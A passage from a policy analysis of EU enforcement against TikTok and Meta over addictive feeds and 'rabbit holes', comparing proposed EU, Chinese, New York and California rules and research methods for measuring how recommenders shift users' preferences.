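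The complaint about uncertainty seems right for Article 35 but much weaker for Article 34. TikTok could not have known in advance exactly how much infinite scroll the Commission would tolerate. But the Act names recommender design as something to assess, and TikTok didn't need a precise definition of addiction to see that children's use of the app at night was worth examining. Proof of causation also matters less for assessment, because companies must look for foreseeable effects as well as proven ones.

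### The same charge against Facebook and Instagram

The Commission brought similar preliminary findings against Meta on 10 July 2026, in an investigation opened in May 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that the Commission again used the phrase "autopilot mode" and told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default on Facebook and Instagram. The maximum fine would be about $12 billion, 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $201 billion. Meta has the right to reply before any final decision.

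Turning these features off would make it easier to stop, since a user would have to choose to see more. But the feed could still select the same videos by the same criteria. In the worked example, the feed gains from converting its users whether they swipe, click or wait for the next item. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Instagram, but it had issued no preliminary findings on them by 6 November.

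### The November findings on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission turned to TikTok's recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. This can be harmful when the content concerns subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes a further passage, which says that when users repeatedly watch or like videos on subjects such as weight loss, the system takes this activity as "positive signs of interest" and shows them similar videos.

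The Commission alleges breaches of both articles. It says TikTok did not adequately assess how the algorithm might lead people into rabbit holes or take effective measures against them. Officials gave journalists more detail at a briefing, reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). They had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. One such video is harmless, but an official described chains of hundreds or even thousands of them.

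The officials also said that TikTok's ways out of a rabbit hole don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the Commission's explanation is that the algorithm gives viewing time and interactions more weight than users' stated wishes.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed gives a video 0.01 points for each second it predicts a user will watch. If it predicts 45 seconds for a video about loneliness and 20 for one about hiking, they score 0.45 and 0.20. If pressing "not interested" takes 0.1 off similar videos, the loneliness video still ranks first, with 0.35. If it takes off 0.3, the loneliness video drops to 0.15 and the hiking video ranks first. But if that larger deduction halves after a week, the loneliness video rises to 0.30 and ranks first again,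 even though the user hasn't changed her mind.

Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, and make user controls more accessible. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm. The minors guidelines already recommended favouring explicit signals for children. The new demand covers the whole "For You" feed and rests on Articles 34 and 35, so it would protect adults too.

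TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture. It also said it gave users direct, intuitive control over what they see. TikTok can now examine the evidence and respond. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says a fine could come in 2027. If this case took as long as the case against X, the decision would come in April 2028.

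### What TikTok's risk report admits

TikTok had described much of the problem itself in its 2025 risk report, which has a section on "Concentrated Content", TikTok's name for a run of similar videos. Isola, who examined the report, found that TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what users see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if each video complies with the rules. TikTok would therefore find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

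The ratings are less informative because they cover a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks", which includes long hours of use, comparison with other people and dangerous challenges as well as rabbit holes. TikTok rated the severity of harm "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely", which gave an overall risk of "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. The overall rating could have fallen this way if the safeguards had greatly reduced the danger from challenges and done nothing about rabbit holes. Isola adds that TikTok provided little information about what users saw after an initial video, such as how often similar ones followed or whether they became more extreme.

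TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which means spreading out videos on certain themes so that users don't see several in a row. Chapman and Steinberg list the themes, which include borderline extreme dieting and "mental health narratives". TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows, and says only that it adjusts its "risk tolerance based on the latest information". The amount matters because a rule against showing two sad videos in a row would still allow 50 in every 100. Dispersion also depends on how TikTok sorts videos into themes. If its software filed one weight-loss video under cooking, another under fashion and a third under sport, a user could see all three in a row.

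The report's evidence that risks had fallen does not show whether this safeguard works. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, but TikTok cited videos it had removed after user reports, including 20,766 under its rules on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its rules on dangerous activities and challenges. TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts the number of people using TikTok in the EU at 170 million, so about 1.5% of them had used the filter. The rest may have been content without it or may never have found it.

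TikTok may have had much better evidence. According to Bloomberg, an internal review found that the company had used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022, after his feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. His death does not show that the changes would have saved him. By comparing the control group with its other users, TikTok should have been able to measure how much the changes reduced repetition, but its risk report does not include this information.

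### Which mechanism the Commission describes

Suppose a teenager who feels low stops at a video about loneliness and watches it twice. More such videos might follow for at least three reasons.

The system may have counted her watching as interest when she watched because the video upset her and she wanted no more like it. In that case, her preferences need not have changed.

She may also have had some interest in the subject, which the extra videos strengthened. She then watches more of them, and the feed responds to that too. This feedback loop can occur even if the recommender has no incentive to change her.

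In Russell's version, the feed would show her videos about loneliness because users who become absorbed in them watch more in later weeks. It would do so even if a comedy clip would hold her attention better today.

The Commission's public description fits a misreading or a feedback loop. The Commission explains how the feed responds to what a user has done, but does not allege that TikTok's system gains by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test gives the same answer, because a feed that works as the Commission describes would treat a long look as interest even if recommendations could not affect anyone's preferences.

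One official told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model" built primarily on engagement. That sounds closer to Russell's critique, but a company can profit from viewing time without rewarding its feed for changing users. It can show sad videos to people who are already sad. The feed would be rewarded for making them sadder only if its training, or the company's choice between versions, counted the extra viewing that followed.

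The evidence described so far could not settle this either. An official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for showing that a feed keeps repeating a theme, since anyone can count the videos, but it is not enough to show why the feed does so. The Commission also has internal documents, so it may know more about TikTok's training than it has made public.

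Tests with artificial accounts also can't show how a user's preferences change. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes Amnesty International research in which an account set up as a child's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in under an hour. Researchers operated the account, so the test shows only how quickly the feed reacts. The result still makes the loop more worrying, since a real teenager who paused on a few sad videos could get the same stream.

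The Commission does not need to choose between these explanations to enforce Articles 34 and 35. Those articles concern risks and safeguards, and a harmful run of videos is a risk whatever produced it. Which explanation is right matters more for the remedy.

### Why changing the signals may address both

If TikTok stopped treating viewing time as a sign of interest, the teenager's second look at the loneliness video would not bring her more like it. This would correct the misreading and weaken the loop, but not necessarily end it. If the videos made her seek out the subject and ask for more, her explicit signals would begin to drive the loop instead.

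Whether a feed has an incentive to change a user depends on how the change affects its reward. In the worked example, a user who would click on half of moderate items and 40% of polarising ones is converted, and then clicks on 80% of polarising ones. Suppose the company rewards the feed only when she says she wanted the item. If conversion makes her click compulsively but she still wants only 40% of polarising items, the feed's average reward is 0.5 per moderate item and 0.4 per polarising one, however many items it shows, so it gains nothing by converting her. But if after conversion she also says she wants 80% of polarising items, the feed still gains by converting her, because its total reward over ten items is 6.21 with conversion and 5.00 without, as before.

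Explicit signals would thus remove the reward for making people watch what they don't want, but not the reward for changing what they want.

It also matters where TikTok stops using viewing time. A company can use it in at least three places, and the Commission's demand, as reported, doesn't clearly cover them all:

| Where the company stops using viewing time | Misreading or feedback loop | Incentive to change users |
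|---|---|---|
| The record of each user's interests | Weaker, because a long look no longer counts as interest | Remains if the feed still earns more when people watch longer |
| The score or reward that the feed maximises | Weaker, because the videos that hold people longest lose their advantage | No direct reward for making people watch longer |
| The tests that decide which version of the feed to keep | Little direct effect | The company no longer keeps a version because it makes people watch longer |

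The last row is easy to overlook. TikTok could remove viewing time from its recommender and still test a hundred combinations of explicit signals, keeping whichever made people watch longest. Krueger and colleagues found that selection between models can reveal an incentive that their training had kept hidden. The 5% limit on screen-time tools suggests that TikTok has judged at least some changes by viewing time. The regular tests the Commission wants might help, but only if they measure repetition and well-being as well as time spent.

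Dropping viewing time and changing nothing else could make matters worse. The cooking clip and the political rant from the earlier example scored 0.6 and 0.95 with viewing time included. Without it, they score 0.2 and 0.65. The rant now has more than three times the clip's score, because comments count for more of the total. Much of any improvement would therefore have to come from the demand for explicit preferences.

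Martin's account of the briefing suggests that officials understand this, since they want recommendations to follow what users explicitly say instead of implicit signals of any kind. Likes are difficult to classify because users press the button deliberately, but not always to ask for more of the same. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people may like or share a video because they think the subject deserves attention. The Commission also treats likes as interactions that the system can misread. A "more like this" button would be clearer, but many users would probably never press it, and the feed would have little information about them.

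Following users' stated wishes can also harm them. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for weight-loss videos, and a feed that showed them would lead her into the same rabbit hole. TikTok would still need dispersion, or something like it, for such cases. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became calmer but more one-sided.

Even so, giving more weight to what users ask for has an advantage over relying on dispersion alone, because neither TikTok nor the Commission has to decide which lawful subjects are dangerous in quantity. A dispersion rule about "mental health narratives" may push down a video by somebody describing her recovery. Avoiding such judgements should help the Commission if TikTok argues that the remedy is disproportionate. TikTok could still object that viewing time is its best evidence of what users enjoy when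 they give no explicit feedback. The Commission would then have to show that a less drastic change, such as a "not interested" button with a lasting effect, would not be enough.

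## Proposed and foreign rules on addictive feeds

The Digital Services Act does not define addictive design, which is one of lawyers' complaints about the TikTok case. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that two Commission proposals have brought the term into the operative provisions of EU legislative texts for the first time. The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, concerns children, while the Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would protect consumers of any age. Neither is law yet. China, New York and California have already adopted rules on addictive feeds, and they define the problem in quite different ways.

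### Manipulative interfaces and the decision to keep scrolling

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that work "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or are otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the scope is much wider, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just to platforms, and would close a gap in Article 25, which doesn't cover practices that fall under the 2005 directive.

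An annex lists interface tricks that would be illegal in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten, including false low-stock claims and nagging pop-ups. Because Article 10 repeats so much of Article 25, it leaves the same doubt about whether the ranking of posts is part of an interface.

The general ban on unfair practices, which the proposal carries over from the directive, looks more useful against feeds because it isn't limited to interfaces. Under the directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The distortion must lead them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that such decisions include continuing to use a service, not only buying something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and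 Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a clarification of how authorities and courts had come to interpret the directive, so a regulator might be able to make that argument already.

To apply the AI Act's ban to a feed, an authority has to identify a decision that the feed distorted. The most promising candidate is the user's decision to keep using the feed. The Digital Fairness Act would make clear that this kind of decision counts, at least in consumer law, where the general ban does not require significant harm. Suppose a platform's own tests showed that a new ranking model kept people watching for 40 minutes when they had meant to stop after 10. A regulator could treat the extra half hour as a series of distorted decisions.

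The regulator would still have to show that the feed impaired people's ability to decide. As under the AI Act, this is easier to show for compulsive use than for a change in preferences.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to Stanciuc, services must let users disable features if companies designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that effect. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, adds misleading push notifications.

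Neither account includes personalised recommendation. In early 2025 the Commission was considering, among other options, letting users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One possible reason for leaving it out is that very large platforms already have to offer a feed without profiling, though smaller services do not.

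A regulator could still argue that a recommender meets the general test. A company that trains its feed to maximise viewing time can reasonably foresee that some people will watch compulsively. In its Digital Services Act case against TikTok, the Commission has also counted the highly personalised recommender among the app's addictive features. A platform would probably reply that the ranking is the service, not a feature of it, and that lawmakers would have named something so important if they had meant to include it. Both arguments seem reasonable.

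The Commission could try to settle the question later by adding recommendation to the list through a delegated act, which lets it supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog questions how far the Commission may use such acts to extend the list of forbidden interface tricks, because only the legislature may change a law's essential elements. The same doubt would apply to a switch for every personalised feed in the EU, a bigger change than adding one more kind of pop-up.

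Sibony and colleagues welcome the delegated powers but think they are too narrow. The act would let the Commission update the lists of banned digital practices and addictive features, but not the rest of the blacklist. They would move the powers to Article 5, which contains the general rule on unfairness, so that the powers covered every kind of practice. This might avoid the argument over whether a feed's ranking is an interface, a feature or neither. They also call the act's title a misnomer because the act would govern offline selling too.

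### Whether the features should start switched off

Most of the public criticism concerns the default setting. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She thinks the Commission's proposal leaves people to protect themselves from techniques that companies design and test. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, also wants such features off by default.

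Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, accepts that addictive design can harm adults, but says many of them like some of the features. Her example was streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has exercised or practised a language. The Commission wants adults to choose, using a "very visible" control.

That is a good reason not to ban streaks for adults, but a weaker reason to leave them on by default, because a runner who likes them could turn them on. The low use of TikTok's keyword filter also gives the critics some support.

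EDRi's other evidence is less convincing. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. The figure covers only people who already supported EU action, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants.

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in Parliament, predicts that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner" that makes users accept or reject a list of features whenever they open a site. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, shares this worry, although he calls the general ban on manipulative design ambitious. But turning the features off by default could also lead to banners. Websites show cookie banners because they need permission before they track people, and a video app that needed permission for autoplay would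 presumably ask for it as often as the law allowed. The proposed ban on repeatedly prompting people to reconsider a choice might therefore matter as much as the default.

Domínguez de Olazábal also notes that some addictive features might already be illegal under the general ban on unfair practices or the new ban on manipulative interfaces. If a company could answer such a charge by pointing to its off switch, Article 17 would weaken consumers' existing protection. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding one sentence stating that offering the switch is not a defence.

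A deeper objection is that companies would still have a reason to keep people watching. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), who argued for an ambitious act before the proposal appeared, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company that loses autoplay will look for a substitute.

### The Commission's powers and the industry's reply

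A directive binds companies only through national law, so the Commission cannot enforce it against them itself. This is an important reason for proposing a regulation. Article 30(4) would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements across the EU, and Article 35(6) would let it impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would handle other cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal and may change it considerably.

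The technology industry's main objection is that the Digital Fairness Act would duplicate other EU legislation. CCIA Europe, an industry association, says the Digital Services Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and the KIDS Act proposal already cover much of the same conduct, and that several authorities would supervise similar practices under different laws (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge*). Retailers' associations likewise asked lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

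This complaint has some merit for the largest platforms, because the Commission is already pursuing TikTok and Meta over addictive design and could eventually bring a second case about the same features under consumer law. The complaint is much weaker for a mobile game or a video-streaming service, because the Digital Services Act's duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

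CCIA Europe also objects to the definition of a vulnerable consumer, which would include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance. It fears that companies would have to monitor users to find out who is addicted or in financial trouble. The proposal's articles on personalised advertising and pricing partly address this by stating that traders need not process extra personal data to identify vulnerable people. But a feed company may not need extra data, since its recommender may already respond to a person's vulnerability without anyone having labelled it.

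### Children under the KIDS Act

The proposed KIDS Act would prohibit for children the kinds of features that the Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off. Ströbele Romero gives endless scrolling and autoplay as examples. Kitson (2026) notes in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the Commission has also announced plans to ban children under 13 from social media.

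A ban on endless scrolling would not affect how a company ranks posts. A week before the proposal, a senior Commission official said the rules could cover recommender systems as well as addictive design (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don'ts list, EU official says*). The official presented this only as a possibility, so the remark is weak evidence of what the proposal requires of recommender systems.

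Members of the European Parliament had asked for something more precise in 2025. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* records their call to ban "engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors" and to stop recommenders from using profiling to select what minors see. The first demand concerns the feed's objective and the second the personal data it uses, so a company could meet either one without the other. For example, it could stop maximising engagement but still use a child's full history to predict which videos she would later say had been worth watching.

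### China's ban on models that induce addiction

China regulates recommendation models directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022 and remain its main rules on feeds. Article 8 requires companies to review their algorithms regularly and forbids models that violate the law or ethics, for example by inducing users to become addicted or spend excessively. It protects adults as well as children and contains no exception for parental consent. Article 18 forbids companies from using algorithmic recommendation to get minors addicted to the internet.

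The provisions do not define addiction or specify how a regulator should establish that a model induced it. A company therefore can't be sure in advance whether its feed is legal, a problem that critics of a broad EU ban also feared. The fines are small. If a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, regulators can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. They can also order it to temporarily stop publishing new content, which would cost a large platform far more than the fine.

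The same provisions contain two rules like those in the Digital Services Act. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendation or choose an option that does not target their characteristics, and let them select or delete the tags that describe their interests. Companies must also publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of their recommenders. "Purposes" is closer to the training objective than the EU law's "main parameters", but a company could say its purpose is to help people find videos they enjoy without disclosing anything about rewards or time horizons.

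China's internet regulator returned to the subject in November 2024 with a campaign against "information cocoons", in which a feed keeps showing a person the same kind of content. It told platforms to stop using highly similar content to get users hooked. The Commission has a similar concern about rabbit holes on TikTok.

The Chinese rules also show a danger of letting a government judge what feeds do to people. Article 6 tells companies to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". A regulator with that power can object to a feed for making users compulsive or for interesting them in subjects the government dislikes. The risk is lower where independent courts review the regulator's decisions, but it is still a good reason for an EU ban to define the forbidden influence narrowly.

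### New York's and California's definitions

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars companies from providing an addictive feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's verifiable consent. It defines an addictive feed as one that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of user-generated media based on information associated with the user or the user's device. The Act doesn't require proof that anybody is addicted.

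The exceptions determine what kind of feed a teenager can still get. A platform may use:

- information that it does not persistently associate with the user and that does not concern her past interactions with other people's posts
- her privacy and accessibility settings, and technical information about her device
- her express requests, such as following an account or asking to block or prioritise its posts
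- a search she has just made

Private messages are also exempt, as is the next item in an existing series from the same source. A teenager who follows a football club can therefore see its posts, in chronological order for instance, but the platform can't use the fact that she watched two matches to the end to show her more football. The law allows most explicit signals and excludes implicit ones. This is similar to what the Commission wants from TikTok, except that the law lets a parent agree to the old feed.

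California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (Senate Bill 976), which became law in September 2024, uses nearly the same definition and similar exceptions, and it also allows such feeds with parental consent. Its default settings for minors' accounts include a one-hour daily limit on the addictive feed, which a parent can change. Before 1 January 2027, the law's restrictions apply only if a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From that date, a company must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before providing an addictive feed without parental consent.

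"Addictive" is a misleading name for both definitions. They cover a feed that uses a girl's viewing history to recommend chemistry lessons from other users, even if she watches for ten minutes a week, but not a feed that shows every teenager in the country the same extremely gripping videos. But the definitions are much easier to apply than China's, because an authority has to find out which data the feed uses and doesn't have to decide whether the feed is addictive.

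The New York ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. In September 2025, she published proposed rules that include methods for checking users' ages and obtaining parental consent. Violations can cost up to $5,000 each.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, soon challenged the California law in court, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit declined to block the restrictions on feeds, though it did block a requirement to hide the number of likes by default. The judges thought that whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how that feed works, so NetChoice could not argue the point on behalf of all its members. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own challenges two months later.

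In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a company's own content standards as protected speech, but left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is protected too. Protection may be weaker the more closely a feed follows clicks. A company defending its feed in the US therefore has reason to stress its editorial judgement, but in a European case about manipulation it would rather say that the feed just follows what users like.

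### Interface, data, objective or effect

| Rule | Protects | Main target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | All consumers | Interface | Proposed November 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | All consumers | Interface features, judged partly by their foreseeable effect | Proposed November 2026 |
| KIDS Act, ban on addictive features | Children | Interface features | Proposed September 2026 |
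| China, Article 8 | All users | Effect of the model on users | In force since March 2022 |
| New York | Under-18s | Data | Enacted June 2024; starts 180 days after final rules |
| California | Under-18s | Data, with some interface defaults | Enacted September 2024; companies challenged it in court |

Russell's argument requires that a feed's objective reward later engagement and that the feed affect users in ways that increase that engagement. It doesn't depend on a particular interface or on a profile of each user. Rules about interfaces and data can still reduce how much a feed gains by changing people, sometimes enough to remove the incentive to change them.

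Switching off autoplay could remove a feed's incentive to polarise a user. In the worked example, converting the user increases clicks only if the discount factor is above 0.625. When the feed counts clicks within one session, the chance that she goes on to another item acts as the discount factor. If that chance is 0.9 with autoplay, she sees ten items on average, and polarising her increases clicks. If switching off autoplay cuts the chance to 0.6, she sees 2.5 items on average, and the feed gets 1.23 clicks by polarising her, compared with 1.25 if it doesn't. But the incentive returns if the company also counts her clicks tomorrow, or keeps whichever model gets the most clicks over a month.

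Limiting data makes it harder to target the users whom a feed can change. Suppose part of the audience reacts as she does, while everyone else clicks on half of moderate items and a tenth of polarising ones, however many they see. If everybody is shown the same ten items, the feed gains from making them polarising only if more than about 77% of the audience is like her. A personalised feed that can identify such users gains from converting them even if they are one in ten. New York's and California's rules could therefore remove much of the incentive to change users when the audience is varied, but not when most people are susceptible to the same thing.

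China's rule addresses an effect of feeds, but that effect is addiction rather than the change in preferences that Russell describes. A feed could make a user's interests narrower and more predictable without increasing the time she spends on it, or keep her up late every night without changing what she wants.

Of these ideas, only the European lawmakers' call to ban engagement-based recommenders for minors targets the objective a recommender maximises. The ban would also cover short-horizon feeds, including those with no incentive to change their users. It might still allow a feed that optimised for children's survey answers and learned to influence those answers. A narrower rule could forbid companies to reward a feed for engagement that results from changes in its users' preferences, but a regulator would have to separate that engagement from the clicks a feed gets by finding better videos.

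## How a harmful change in preferences could be measured and proved

A regulator who suspected a feed of harming people by changing what they want would have to determine whether the feed caused the change and whether the change was wrongful. Better data could settle whether the feed caused it. Deciding whether the change was wrongful also requires a standard for judging changes, and every standard researchers have proposed gives bad results in some cases.

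### Predicting what a feed would do to its users

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method has four steps:

1. The company trains a model on records of what earlier feeds showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's preferences at each moment, and training adjusts the estimates until they predict her next choice well.
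2. The company runs the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers items, the model predicts the choice and the user's next preferences, and the cycle repeats.
3. The company compares the predicted preferences with a baseline of "safe shifts", meaning changes it is willing to trust. One baseline is no change at all. Another is the change that a feed of random items would produce, which the paper calls natural preference shifts.
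4. The company trains the recommender again, with a penalty for moving users away from the baseline.

The size of a departure from the baseline is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is her preferences under the new feed, and vₜ is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. D is large if she likes what she is choosing but would not have liked it otherwise.

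In the worked example, ten polarising items get 6.21 clicks on average, but they would get only 4.00 from a user whose preferences had not changed, so the departure is 2.21. If the company deducts at least 0.55 of a click for each unit of departure, the polarising feed scores below the moderate one's 5.00. The random baseline is more lenient because a feed with equal numbers of moderate and polarising items would itself convert about 65% of such users within ten items. Measured against that baseline, the departure shrinks to 0.82 and the deduction has to be about 1.5 clicks per unit. A random feed is therefore a poor baseline if many items in the catalogue change users' preferences.

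Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can directly check an estimate of a real person's preferences. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, and most users started near the same point. Users chose more consistently near two other points, so a feed could gain engagement by shifting users' preferences there. The simulation therefore builds in Russell's idea about predictable users. The results below show how much users valued the items they chose, and how much they would have valued the same items with other preferences.

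| Feed | With the preferences they ended up having | With their original preferences | With the preferences a random feed would have given them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed got the most engagement, but from items that would have had negative value for the same people on either baseline. The penalty largely fixed this problem. The paper describes the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the long-horizon feed, a drop few companies would consider small. It was only about 8% lower than with the short-horizon feed.

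These figures come from the simulation's true rules for how users change, which a real company would not know. The learned model still ranked the feeds correctly, but it underestimated the long-horizon feed's departure from the random baseline, giving 3.53 instead of 8.58. A regulator could reasonably use such a model to compare two versions of a feed, but not to measure how much either one had changed people.

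The method also assumes a known rule for how preferences turn into choices, though it still worked when the researchers made that rule somewhat wrong. Real people's preferences are harder to estimate because people can close the app, which the simulated users could not, and because different preferences can produce identical choices. Somebody who stops clicking on cooking videos may have lost interest in cooking, or the videos may have got worse.

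### Tests on real people

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole method on a deployed feed, but *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested something close to the method's random baseline on real users. Kalra worked with a large Indian platform, similar to TikTok, that replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts for most of 2023. The analysis compares 63,041 active Hindi-language users from that group with 168,773 who kept the usual feed.

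Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app. But when they did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. In surveys, the groups showed no difference in political attitudes, and the results were precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that users mostly bring their existing tastes to the app.

This is better evidence against Russell's third premise than the null results from Facebook, because random posts don't depend on whom a user already follows. But as on Facebook, removing the algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. The users whose feeds changed most also spent more time on other apps, whose algorithms presumably kept choosing content for them.

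Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, instead looked for a trend, using public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. The measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up the signals of middling interest in a category that appear in a reader's ratings between a period of unusually strong interest and one of unusually weak interest. A higher total is supposed to mean that the reader had to work harder to show that her tastes had changed. Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the period.

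Rystrøm rightly says this is no "smoking gun". The data contain only ratings, not recommendations, and the measure covers only about 51,000 heavy raters who had changed their tastes. The study also had no comparison group, so any other change in bookselling over those twenty years could explain the trend.

Other methods capture only part of the process. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks changes in real readers' tastes. One reader's interest in children's books fell sharply, but this may be because her children grew up, not because of the recommender. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that one such method, which learns a causal graph from data, deals mainly with outside causes of preference change, not the recommender's influence. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*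 (2023) separates the recommender's effect on viewing from users' own choices, but it uses bots, which have no preferences that could change.

### When a change is wrongful

Suppose a feed shows a few birdwatching videos to Maria, who has never thought about birds, and a year later she spends her weekends birdwatching. The same feed shows posts about self-harm to Jonas, who is feeling low, and a year later he looks for them every night. Almost anyone would want a standard that counts only the second change as harmful.

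If we judge both cases by Maria's and Jonas's original preferences, both count as harmful, since Maria had no interest in birds at first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, add in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that this standard can lock people into their original preferences. If Jonas had already wanted the posts when he opened his account, a feed that served his original preferences would keep showing them to him even after he wanted to stop.

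If we compare people with how they would have changed without the feed, Maria's hobby still counts as a departure. What happened to Jonas may not, if he was unhappy enough that he would have found such posts anyway. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the 2022 penalty promising but its execution lacking, because some people welcome a change that a recommender caused. Causal analysis cannot show whether a person welcomes such a change.

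Judging a change by whether the person later endorses it gives the right result for Maria, who is glad she took up birdwatching. But after a year Jonas may also say that the posts are the only thing that understands him, and by this standard the feed that led him there would be acceptable. Carroll and colleagues think the standard places no limit on how a system may influence people, because it ignores everything they wanted beforehand. Asking Jonas after he has recovered would probably produce a different answer, but someone would then have to decide which of his later views counts.

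Like Russell, Ashton and Franklin would ask people about their meta-preferences, but they include preferences about one's own tastes as well as about how those tastes change. A person can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. Maria might have said at the start that she would be happy to discover a hobby, and Jonas that he didn't want his feed to make him dwell on his worst moods. The platform could warn users about likely effects, as film ratings do.

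This standard gives the right answer in both cases if somebody asked early enough. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender might also learn to change users' meta-preferences, and then change their other preferences with their permission. The standard also fails if Jonas already wanted to sink further when he joined.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and find that each either permits undesirable influence or forbids too much. Their most cautious one accepts a feed only if it does at least as well as having no feed, as judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In symbols, with θ for a set of preferences, π for the feed's policy and π₀ for doing nothing, the condition is

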